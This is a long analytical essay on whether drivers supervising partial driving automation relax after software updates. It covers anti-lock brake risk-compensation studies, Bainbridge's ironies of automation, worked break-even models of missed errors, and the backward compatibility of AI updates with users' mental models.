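Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They are more like a software update than seat belts are, because they change how the car behaves and are meant to prevent the crash itself. Some of the strongest evidence for risk compensation also comes from anti-lock brakes.

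The best-known study took place in Munich in the 1980s, when antilock brakes were still uncommon but had done very well in tests. Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested a prediction of Wilde's theory, that the brakes would prevent no accidents because drivers would become less careful. As they describe in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs that were identical except that only some had antilock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

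The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Vrolix also reports that their drivers went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and were more often in situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. They also braked extremely hard more often. In the same company's accident records for a later year, the two groups did not differ in the number or severity of accidents, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

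Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than most of the seat-belt studies, because it prevents careful drivers from choosing the safer car. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified several mechanisms, including that drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, so the offset involved attention as well as speed.

This evidence still has three limitations. Accidents are rare, so a study of a single fleet could have missed a modest benefit. The main accident data and the observations of driving come from different years, so they cannot show that faster driving is why the expected benefit did not appear. Taxi drivers also earn more when they finish trips sooner, so they have an unusually strong reason to drive faster when they have better brakes.

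Taxi drivers in Oslo showed a similar tendency. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) used video recordings of taxis travelling between the city and the airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 90 kilometres an hour, those gaps are 55 and 70 metres. The researchers concluded that drivers compensated less for airbags, which have no effect until a crash, than for anti-lock brakes.

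Crash records from ordinary drivers show that some of the missing benefit has causes other than risk-taking. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads in five American states, a car with anti-lock brakes was 32 per cent less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, probably because it could stop faster than the car following it. The net effect was about zero, even though the drivers with anti-lock brakes had not necessarily driven less carefully. On dry roads, their cars were 23 per cent more likely to hit a moving vehicle in front, which does suggest faster driving or closer following.

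Some drivers may also have been unable to use the brakes properly. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among women and older men with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that the design kept many people from benefiting even when they understood it. Physical differences between drivers were one possible explanation. An upgrade can therefore fail to bring the expected benefit because of risk compensation, trouble it causes for other road users, or people's inability to operate it well, and the accident totals look the same in each case.

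### When to expect it after an update

Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. They must notice the change, be affected by it, have a motive to behave differently, and be free to do so. If any of these is missing, he does not expect compensation. He had physical equipment and traffic laws in mind, but the conditions apply naturally to software.

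Whether a driver notices an update depends heavily on how often the old version failed. The commuter passes about ten exits in a working week. If the steering used to fail at one exit in 20 and now fails at one in 200, failures go from one every two weeks to one every 20 weeks, and the commuter will probably notice within a couple of months. If the rate instead drops from one exit in 2,000 to one in 20,000, failures go from about one every four years to about one every 40 years, and few drivers would ever detect that from experience. Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016) make the related point in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that drivers find a system's limits hard to notice and understand when they rarely reach them.

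By Hedlund's first condition, then, removing rare errors should keep nearly all of its benefit unless the manufacturer announces the change. An announcement lets drivers respond to an improvement they could not have noticed themselves, and they may overestimate it.

Risk compensation may not require conscious awareness. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The people in helmets took more risks in laboratory tests, although the researchers had introduced the helmet only as a mount and it could not have protected them in the tests. This seems to count against Hedlund's first condition, but it's a single laboratory study, and psychologists have often struggled to replicate priming effects of this kind. The evidence is too weak to assume that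 a driver relaxes after an update they know nothing about.

The second condition is that the change affects the person's physical task, attitude or sense of danger. Better lane centring does this on every trip, because the driver has less steering to do. An update that makes the car brake a little sooner in an emergency may not affect the driver for years. This difference may explain why drivers seem to compensate more for better brakes than for airbags, although Vrolix reports some insurance studies in which injury claims rose after airbags became standard. Most capability updates to partial automation resemble better brakes, because they change how the car drives every day.

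Elvik adds that people are more likely to adapt to a measure if they had already adapted to the risk it removes. Drivers who slowed down on a narrow road, for example, will speed up once it is widened. Similarly, a commuter who has been taking over before every bad exit can stop once they learn that the steering holds, whereas a driver who never used the system at exits has much less to change. The supervisors who compensated most carefully for the old version may therefore change their behaviour most after the update.

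The third condition is a motive. For the Munich taxi drivers it was probably money. A commuter gains a few minutes by driving faster, but may gain more by answering messages or by not having to concentrate after a long day. Someone who enjoys driving or has a frightened passenger may gain nothing and so not change their behaviour. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, treats motives as necessary but not sufficient, because drivers also need an opportunity to act on them.

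That opportunity is Hedlund's fourth condition. He thought drivers had plenty of it because the police enforce most traffic laws loosely. Partial automation is unusual because the car's own attention checks can restrict the driver. If a manufacturer improves the steering and tightens these checks in the same release, drivers will find it harder to respond to the improvement by using their phones, but they can still set a higher speed.

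## How monitoring differs from controlling, and when a better system is less safe to supervise

The best evidence for risk compensation comes from people who were driving, such as the Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes, who still steered, braked and chose their own speed. Someone who supervises partial automation has different ways of being careful and much less feedback to learn from, so these findings may not apply to them.

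### The same bend, steered and supervised

Suppose the commuter steers through a long bend by hand on a wet evening, slowing from 110 to 95 kilometres an hour and leaving a longer gap to the car in front. These precautions help even with hazards the commuter doesn't foresee, because a slower car stops sooner whatever the reason. Feedback is also almost immediate. A driver who turns the wheel too little sees and feels the car run wide, and corrects it within a second or so. A driver who looks at a passenger for three seconds will often find that the car has wandered a little, a mild and useful warning.

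On another evening the car steers and the commuter supervises. They can still set a lower speed, but most of their care now goes into how closely they watch, when they step in and whether they use the system on that road at all. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* reports that, in recordings covering six to eight weeks, drivers had partial automation switched on more than 70 per cent of the time but were less likely to use it when the driving was demanding. Watching only helps if the driver is doing it when something goes wrong, and a lapse usually has no visible result. If the commuter turns to the passenger for three seconds, the car will usually still be in the middle of its lane when they look back.

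A rough calculation shows how little a monitor learns from lapses. Suppose a car's automated system makes 10 errors per 1,000 hours that need the driver to step in, and the driver looks away 100 times an hour for three seconds each time. An error then begins during one glance away in 120,000, or about once in 1,200 hours. For someone who drives 250 hours a year, that is about once in five years. If an update cuts the errors to 2 per 1,000 hours, it is once in 24 years. Looking away during an error is as risky as before, but the driver has a fifth as many chances to find that out. Risk homeostasis assumes that people feel a change in risk and respond to it, which is plausible for a taxi driver taking a bend too fast, but a monitor can feel very little of the change.

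### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they go wrong.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator changes a setting with few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. Someone who used to run the plant by hand but has spent years watching it may perform like the beginner. They also take over only when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

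The operator also needs to know what is going on at that moment, which later researchers call situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic controller doesn't have that time. A driver who has been steering probably knows, without having thought about it, that there is a van in the next lane, while one who has been monitoring and has just looked up has to find out. The monitoring driver may notice a steering error in time and still swerve into the van.

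Watching is also difficult in itself. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. This may be too pessimistic for driving, because traffic changes all the time even when the car makes no mistakes. But rare errors are hard to catch even for someone who is looking at them. Suppose the car drifts noticeably off centre 100 times in 1,000 hours, and 90 of these drifts are harmless while 10 are the start of a real error. If an update removes 8 of the errors and none of the harmless drifts, the share of drifts that require the driver to act falls from one in 10 to one in 46. A sensible driver will then wait a little longer to see whether the car corrects itself, and will sometimes wait too long, even with their eyes on the road throughout.

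Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Lane centring, for example, might correct for the pull of a tyre that is slowly losing air.

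Her final irony, which applies directly to updates, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. With the error rates above, the commuter would go from encountering two or three errors a year to one every two years, and so lose most of their practice at dealing with them. Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and other people's experiments, and she did not follow operators through an improvement to see whether they got worse.

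### More automation and worse recovery

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to test a prediction they called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. They predicted that as a machine takes over more of a task, the person and machine perform better together in routine work, but the person performs worse when the machine fails.

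The degree of automation is a measure of how much a machine takes over. It rises when the machine handles a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. In a hospital, for instance, a machine might highlight abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver it with an infusion pump.

Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each one and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29 across eleven). These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, so −0.34 could mean that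 people recovered a tenth of a second later or ten seconds later.

The trade-off looked much steeper where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 there, but judging by the results listed for each experiment, that figure seems to be based on only two experiments. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who still choose the actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation.

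Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no significant difference. They also pointed to their own experiment, then unpublished, with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that a higher degree of automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, and that their situation awareness rose.

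In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had tested a failure of the plant, not of the automation. A valve stuck, but the automation that helped crews work through procedures kept working. Help that continues during a fault should, if it has any effect, make people better at handling the fault. They also pointed out that each condition had only eight crews, that the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, and that the awareness test covered which readings were important rather than what the readings were. They accepted, however, that nobody yet knows how far the effect extends to real work.

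The point about the valve is convincing here because a supervisor's main problem is an error made by the automation itself. It does not answer the complaint about students, but that complaint matters less for cars than for power plants. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, and most drivers probably get less instruction than that in supervising lane centring.

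A more serious difficulty in applying the 2014 analysis to updates is that the degree of automation differs from its reliability. An update that lets the car change lanes by itself raises the degree of automation, while one that halves steering errors on roads where the car already steers changes only the reliability. A complete breakdown also differs from a silent failure, because a person may know immediately that the automation has stopped.

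### Dividing the task differently

If monitoring is the problem, leaving the person some of the work might help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) offers some support from a combat flying task. Pilots either did everything themselves, used full automation, or used a version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. They responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept that decision than under full automation.

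George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared two ways of dividing steering between a driver and an automated system. In a simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a country road while cruise control held their speed at 50 kilometres an hour. Under shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and the driver felt the automation's pull throughout. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed against it, then gave way and resumed steering once the driver had let go for more than a second. Once in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

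Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner, by 1.3 standard deviations, and kept slightly further from a collision. They also intervened more often and with less force. The quicker reaction may have come from holding the wheel rather than from watching more closely, since someone already gripping it resists a sudden turn before noticing anything. That resistance helps the motorcyclist as much as a deliberate reaction would. But the drivers had been warned that the system might cause collisions and had then experienced a failure in each of eight drives, so the result is weak evidence about how people would respond to an error that comes once in two years. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary.

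Cars on sale already differ in how much manual steering their partial automation tolerates. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), published by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers whose systems allow some steering. People choose their cars, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the finding suggests that an update can make a system more capable and also keep the driver closer to controlling it. The updates to the two Volvos in the field trial may have done this, because they let drivers steer more before the lane centring disengaged.

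Just telling people their role may change how they sit. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) describes 25 drivers who used the same simulated car under two sets of instructions. One group had to watch the road with hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, and the other only had to be ready to take over on request. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean hands higher on the wheel, the first group averaged 3.60 and the second 2.45. The researchers read this as lower trust in the first group, although both groups reported similar trust in questionnaires. A simpler explanation is that the first group was following its instruction to keep hands on the wheel.

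*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concluded that the two systems affect drivers in markedly different ways, because drivers using cruise control still have to attend to the road while those in a highly automated car can turn to other things. With either system, drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving.

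A simulator study for the US Federal Highway Administration does not show the pattern this would suggest. In *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (Weaver, Chao and Philips, 2022), people drove with lane-keeping assistance, a cruise control that communicates with the car ahead, both systems or neither, and faced a critical event in the first and fourth sessions. Between those sessions, the crash rate fell from 100 to 66.7 per cent among people with both systems, rose from 75 to 91.7 per cent among those with lane-keeping alone, and fell from 91.7 to 75 per cent in the other two groups. The percentages fit groups of twelve, so each change could come down to two to four people. Most people crashed even without assistance, so the event was probably too hard to reveal much about monitoring.

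### The argument in five steps

The claim that lost vigilance can cancel an improvement depends on five premises:

1. The update makes errors rarer.
2. Supervisors notice that the system has become more reliable.
3. They monitor it less.
4. They therefore miss a larger share of the errors that remain.
5. The rise in misses outweighs the fall in errors.

An update may make errors rarer on average without making them rarer for a particular supervisor. A manufacturer counts errors over all the roads its cars drive on, while the commuter uses one route, where the update may have made the car perform worse. The remaining errors may also be more serious, for example if they happen at higher speeds or without the grey symbol that used to give the driver a clue.

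Drivers can be slow to notice an improvement, as with the motorway exits. If errors occur at random, about 8 per cent of drivers at 250 hours a year would go a whole year without an error on the old version (10 errors per 1,000 hours), compared with 61 per cent on the new version (2 per 1,000). A year without errors is decent evidence of an improvement, but drivers may need most of a year to get that evidence.

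Experiments are needed to show whether supervisors monitor less after a system improves, because the existing findings are about using automation or growing used to it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, from the Volvo trial, reports that drivers paid less attention to the road with partial automation than in manual driving. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* reports that they paid more attention with partial automation in the first session, but that after six to eight weeks their attention had fallen on the simpler motorway. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, call the earlier findings on glances away from the road mixed. Habit, fear of a fine and the car's own attention checks could all keep people watching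 a better system.

Less monitoring does not necessarily mean more misses. If drivers first give up their least useful glances, such as those on an empty straight road, they may catch nearly as many errors as before. They might also feel an error through the wheel while looking elsewhere. The example of the drifting car suggests that misses can also rise without any drop in monitoring, because the supervisor mistakes a real error for another harmless wobble.

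The last premise is the hardest to establish because it is about amounts. Evidence that people relax somewhat doesn't show that they relax enough to cancel the whole gain. IIHS reports that partial automation in some BMW and Nissan vehicles brought no safety benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. This could be because drivers relaxed enough to cancel the gain, or because the automation never prevented many crashes in the first place. The comparison also didn't involve an update.

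### The break-even point

The harm from a system's errors is the error rate multiplied by the Probability that the supervisor misses an error and by the average harm from each missed error. Suppose an update cuts errors from 10 to 2 per 1,000 hours, the supervisor used to miss 5 per cent of them, and each missed error is as harmful as before. With the old version, the supervisor missed 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 errors per 1,000 hours. The supervisor would have to miss 0.5 / 2 = 25 per cent of the new version's errors for the harm to be the same.

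| Miss probability after the update | Missed errors per 1,000 hours | Change from the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.1 | −80% |
| 10% | 0.2 | −60% |
| 15% | 0.3 | −40% |
| 25% | 0.5 | none |
| 40% | 0.8 | +60% |

A supervisor can therefore become three times as likely to miss an error and still be much safer than before. Two thirds of the people in *Near-Perfect Automation* missed the one target the automation overlooked, so a miss probability above 25 per cent is quite possible. But this matters only if the probability was low before the update and rises that far because of it.

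More generally, if each error does as much harm as before, reduced vigilance cancels the gain only when the probability of missing an error grows by the same factor by which errors fall, here a factor of five. Because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, this can happen only if the supervisor previously missed no more than 20 per cent of errors. A driver who missed 30 per cent of the old errors let 3 through per 1,000 hours, and would let only 2 through on the new version even if they missed every error.

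The break-even point falls to 12.5 per cent if each remaining error does twice as much damage. If instead the commuter likes the update so much that they use the system for 60 per cent more hours, the break-even point for yearly harm from its errors is about 16 per cent, although some of those extra hours replace manual driving, which has its own risks.

The miss probability can also rise a long way without any change in the supervisor. Suppose that 8 of the 10 old errors per 1,000 hours happened at the bad exits, where the commuter was ready for them and missed 1 per cent, and the other 2 happened in unexpected places, where the commuter missed 21 per cent. The overall miss probability was then 5 per cent. If an update fixes only the exits and the commuter behaves as before elsewhere, the overall miss probability rises to 21 per cent, while missed errors fall only from 0.5 to 0.42 per 1,000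 hours. The update gains little because it removes errors that the commuter was already catching, but somebody comparing the averages might mistake the rise for complacency.

### What a rational supervisor would do

The following model illustrates how even a careful and fully informed person might waste an improvement. It is not a description of real drivers.

Let a be the amount of attention the supervisor gives, k the cost of one unit of it, λ the number of errors per 1,000 hours, c the cost of a missed error, and m(a) the miss probability, which falls as attention rises. The supervisor chooses a to minimise

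k·a + λ·c·m(a)

where the first term is effort and the second is harm. The answer depends on the shape of m.

Suppose that every extra unit of attention removes the same proportion of the remaining misses, so that m = exp(−b·a), where b measures how effective attention is. The total cost is lowest where one more unit of attention costs as much as the harm it prevents:

k = b·λ·c·exp(−b·a), and therefore λ·c·m = k/b

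The harm is k/b, which no longer depends on the error rate. An extra unit of attention reduces harm by b times its current level, so the supervisor adds attention until harm falls to k/b. When the system makes fewer errors, the supervisor reaches that point with less attention.

The example above corresponds to c = 1, b = 1 and k = 0.5. With the old version, the best amount of attention is ln(20), or about 3.0 units, and the supervisor misses 5 per cent of errors. With the new version, it is ln(4), or about 1.4 units, and the supervisor misses 25 per cent, the break-even value. Harm stays the same until errors fall to 0.5 per 1,000 hours, where the best amount of attention reaches zero. From then on the supervisor misses every error, so any further reduction in errors reduces harm by the same amount.

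Now suppose instead that attention has more strongly diminishing returns, with m = 1/(1 + a). The same method gives

1 + a = √(λ·c/k), and therefore λ·c·m = √(k·λ·c)

Harm now falls with the square root of the error rate, as in the optimal-sampling example, where the supervisor glances at intervals. With k = 0.025, the miss rate on the old version is still 5 per cent.

| | Old version | New version, m = exp(−b·a) | New version, m = 1/(1 + a) |
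|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 hours | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention, compared with before | 100% | 46% | 42% |
| Miss probability | 5% | 25% | 11% |
| Missed errors per 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Supervisor's total cost, compared with before | 100% | 60% | 43% |

The supervisor cuts attention by more than half in both cases, but the improvement disappears in one and mostly remains in the other. So researchers cannot tell whether an update improved safety just by measuring how much less people watch. They would also need to know how quickly misses rise as attention falls, which is much harder to measure.

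Harm can even increase when an update reduces a system's errors. Suppose that half-hearted watching is useless, so the supervisor either watches properly and misses 5 per cent of errors, or stops watching and misses them all. Suppose also that the supervisor considers the effort of watching properly as bad as 3 missed errors per 1,000 hours. The old version makes 10 errors per 1,000 hours, so the total burden is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 with watching and 10 without, and the supervisor watches. The new version makes 2, so the burden is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 with watching and 2 without, and the supervisor stops. Missed errors rise fourfold, from 0.5 to 2 per 1,000 hours.

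The supervisor is better off in every version of the example. They could have kept watching as before and missed fewer errors for the same effort, so they change how they watch only if they prefer the result. Part of their gain is time and effort they can spend on other things. A cyclist in the next lane gets none of that and cares only about the missed errors, which stay level in one version, fall by about half in another and quadruple in the last.

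Bystanders are even worse off if the driver ignores the harm to them. If half the harm from a missed error falls on other people and the driver considers only their own half, the rate of missed errors in the exponential version settles at 1 per 1,000 hours instead of 0.5, and stays there after the update.

All of this assumes that supervisors know the error rate, but real supervisors act on their estimate of it. In the exponential version, harm equals k/b times the true rate divided by the believed rate. If an update cuts errors from 10 to 2 per 1,000 hours, a driver who hasn't heard about it and still expects 10 keeps watching as before, and missed errors fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per 1,000 hours. A driver who thinks the update cut errors to 1 misses half of them, or one per 1,000 hours, which is twice as many as with the old software.

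## What supervisors know about a system after an update

How closely a driver watches an updated car depends on what the driver believes about its errors. Few drivers think of errors as a rate per thousand hours. The commuter in the Volvo, for example, knows that the steering drops out at certain exits and copes elsewhere. The commuter uses this mental model to decide where to step in and where to trust the car, and an update can make either part of it outdated.

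### How drivers learn where a system fails

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues describe a person's mental model of a machine as a function m(x), which is true when the person trusts the machine in situation x. A perfect mental model would be true exactly when the machine is right. People build their mental models by trial and error. In a computer game the team devised, players found it easier to learn where a machine went wrong when its errors depended on few features and happened every time those features were present. A driver can easily learn that a system fails wherever a lane line is missing, but it is much harder to learn that it fails at some exits in low sun, perhaps one time in thirty, and the driver may never work that out.

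*Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) surveyed early Tesla owners in spring 2016. Of the Autopilot users, 62 per cent had seen the car do something unexpected, which gave them a chance to learn its limits. About three quarters of the incidents they described involved lane detection, such as the car trying to take an exit ramp. Nearly all of these drivers took over, and most switched Autopilot back on afterwards. Dikmen also cites a 2012 survey by Larsson, in which people who drove more with adaptive cruise control were more aware of its limits.

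Drivers can also learn a system's limits from written warnings. The owner's manual of the 2017 Tesla Model X had more than 50 warnings about Autopilot features, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Most drivers will encounter only a few of the situations described, and they probably forget many of the other warnings because nothing on the road reminds them.

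Such warnings fade partly because drivers forget them, but also because uneventful drives are some evidence against them. Suppose a driver half believes a warning that the steering fails at one hill crest in ten. After 20 crests without trouble, the driver should put the chance that the warning is true at about 11 per cent. The driver is right to reject that failure rate, but may wrongly conclude that the steering never fails when it actually fails at one crest in 100.

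### What an update does to a learned rule

The commuter's rule is to take over before exits with a missing line and let the car steer everywhere else. If an update fixes how the car handles those exits, the commuter no longer needs to take over there. If an update lets the car handle traffic lights, the rule is still right about exits but doesn't cover junctions. If an update makes the car drift on a bridge that the old version crossed well, the rule is wrong to let the car steer there. If an update only adds a reminder to hold the wheel, the whole rule is still right.

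These changes differ in how drivers find out about them. A needless precaution, like the commuter's habit of always taking over early, can go unnoticed for years. A driver who wrongly trusts the car on the bridge will find out when it drifts there, but will benefit from finding out only if they catch the error. A driver whose rule is too narrow has to guess, probably from whatever seems most similar. Someone who has seen the car stop smoothly behind queues may expect it to stop just as well at a red light with no queue.

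Release notes could spare drivers some of this guesswork. When Dikmen asked owners how they had learned about the features of Autopilot updates, 79 per cent said they had read the release notes and 74 per cent had used online forums. About 70 per cent had used at least two sources. Dikmen suggests that people who read in the notes that Autopilot might fail wanted to know what a failure was like in practice. The owners were keen early adopters, and more than half rated themselves expert computer users. The drivers of the two updated Volvos had no comparable notes.

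### Confidence and understanding in the Iowa studies

*Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (Kim, 2024, University of Iowa) directly examines what drivers understand after an update. In the first study, Kim tested whether people who had tried a new feature understood it better than people who had not, and whether they felt surer of their understanding.

People who had tried a system that warns of a collision or intervenes to prevent it were more confident than those who had not, but they understood it no better. When the system was one that helps control the car, people who had tried it did understand it better, though they were not necessarily more confident.

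A plausible explanation is that drivers see some features working more than others. Steering and speed assistance usually works continuously, so drivers soon see how it behaves. A collision system acts only when it detects danger. A driver who sees it brake once for a pedestrian learns that it can work, but not whether it would work at night or for a child stepping out between parked cars. If this explanation is right, updates to emergency functions are the most likely to leave people overconfident.

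In a second study, Kim examined how knowledge of a familiar system carries over to a new one. Shared features were associated with better understanding of the new system, and inconsistencies were associated with difficulty. This suggests that small changes may cause problems of their own, because a driver has little reason to suspect that one old rule no longer holds when almost everything in the car looks and works as before.

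Kim measured people's knowledge and how confident they were in it, but not how well they monitored the car. A driver can answer correctly that the system may miss pedestrians and still look at a phone on a busy street. The results support the idea that an update can raise confidence more than it should, but they don't show whether people with that extra confidence monitor the car less.

### Owners who test each release

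Some drivers look for the changes themselves. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta when and why they switched these systems off. FSD Beta extended partial automation from motorways to ordinary streets. Interviewees gave new software releases as one reason for switching the systems off.

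One driver tried every update on the same sections of road. If the car did something really bad a few times on one section, the driver stopped using the system there until the next update, then tried again. Another saw little point in using the system every day between updates, because it would behave the same way on the same roads. Others said they stopped using a bad release almost entirely. One driver experienced a lot of sudden, needless braking after Tesla stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone, and afterwards used the system only when nobody was close by. The driver considered the change a regression, although drivers cannot easily check what causes such braking.

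Mukherjee and colleagues heard similar accounts from 17 FSD users in 2024. One described having to "restart" trust after each software update by relearning what the car could and could not do. Another used the system only on a stretch of road where it was known to work well. Some of the drivers Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed switched it off in unfamiliar areas, or tightly restricted what it could do there, because they had not tested it on those roads.

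These drivers do roughly the opposite of what the complacency argument predicts. They treat a new version as unproven, watch it closely and restrict its use until they trust it more. So an update can interrupt the slow loss of vigilance that comes with familiarity, at least for some drivers.

These interviews don't show how many drivers behave like this. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through online Tesla communities, where people discuss releases for fun, and 91 per cent of their interviewees were men and 30 per cent engineers. Mukherjee and colleagues recruited through social media and personal referrals, and 15 of their 17 interviewees said they used FSD at least 90 per cent of the time. An owner who never notices updates is unlikely to be in either group. The interviewees also described their own behaviour, and nobody checked their accounts. Even in the smaller group, one man said he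 had fallen asleep on the motorway for a few seconds.

The software of the time also made testing unusually easy. Some FSD Beta users said they could hardly drive ten minutes without having to take over, so they quickly found out whether a new release was any good. This method works much less well with a system that rarely errs. One of Mukherjee's interviewees described familiar junctions where the car behaved the same way 98 times in 100 and then did something different. When the NTSB investigated, Tesla usually released updates every six to eight weeks. A driver who passes such a junction five times a week would make 30 to 40 passes in that time, and would have about a one in two chance of seeing nothing odd before the next version arrives and testing has to start again.

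### Backward compatibility

Users have less to relearn after an update if what they already know about the system still holds. Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. In 2019 Bansal and colleagues applied this idea to people who work with an AI system. They called an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusts the system. Developers rarely know when each user trusts the system, so the team also proposed a stricter definition, which requires the new version to be right in every case where the old one was.

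Few real updates meet that standard, so the team proposed a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update brought no regressions, and 0 means that the new version fails on everything the old one got right. Two updates with the same accuracy can have different scores. If the old version was right on 80 cases in 100 and the new one is right on 85, the score is 1 when the 85 include all of the old 80. It is 75/80, or about 0.94, when the new version fixes ten old errors and makes five new ones.

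Ordinary training does nothing to keep the score high. A learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce a quantity called the loss, L, which is larger the worse the model's predictions are, and L takes no account of the version people have been using. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = L + w × D

The training loss is L + wD, where D equals L on examples the old version got right and zero on all others, and the developer chooses the weight w. A mistake on a case that users could rely on is therefore penalized 1 + w times as heavily as the same mistake elsewhere. The team also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, but this worked less well, partly because the new model also learns the old one's mistakes.

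To see how often the problem arises, the team trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and compared them on three tasks: predicting deaths in hospital, reoffending and unpaid loans. The second model was always better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model of hospital deaths, which made errors on 60 per cent of the cases its predecessor had got right. With the penalty, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, though high compatibility required a larger loss. This was a drastic update, so compatibility is probably higher when a manufacturer refines a mature system.

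The team also tested whether such regressions hurt people's results. Online workers judged 150 objects with the help of an AI adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time. For each object, they could accept its advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or do the work themselves, which was always correct but earned nothing. Always accepting would have earned nothing on average, so to make money workers had to learn which objects the adviser got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 objects, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85 per cent.

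When the update added no new errors, workers did better than they would have with the old version. When it moved some errors to new kinds of object, they did worse than with no update, because they had to relearn where the adviser failed.

The game's payoffs show how this can happen. The made-up figures below are for a worker who has learned all of the old adviser's errors and judges 100 objects. The incompatible update is the one described above, which fixes ten errors and introduces five new ones.

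| Version and what the worker knows | Adviser's accuracy | Advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, errors known | 80% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old rule kept | 85% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, errors relearned | 85% | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update, old rule kept | 85% | 80 | 5 | $2.20 |
| Incompatible update, errors relearned | 85% | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

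A worker who keeps the old rule loses almost a third of their earnings, even though the adviser is more accurate and the compatibility score is 0.94. The worker is as careful as before, but the five new errors fall where the worker had good reason to trust the adviser.

The loss lasts only until the worker has learned the new errors, but earning it back takes much longer. Per 100 objects, the worker is $1.00 worse off than before the update while still using the old rule, and only 20 cents better off after switching to the new one. It therefore takes five objects judged under the new rule to make up for each one judged under the old rule. The workers in the experiment had just 75 objects left after the update, so in a longer game they might have earned more with the more accurate version than with the old one.

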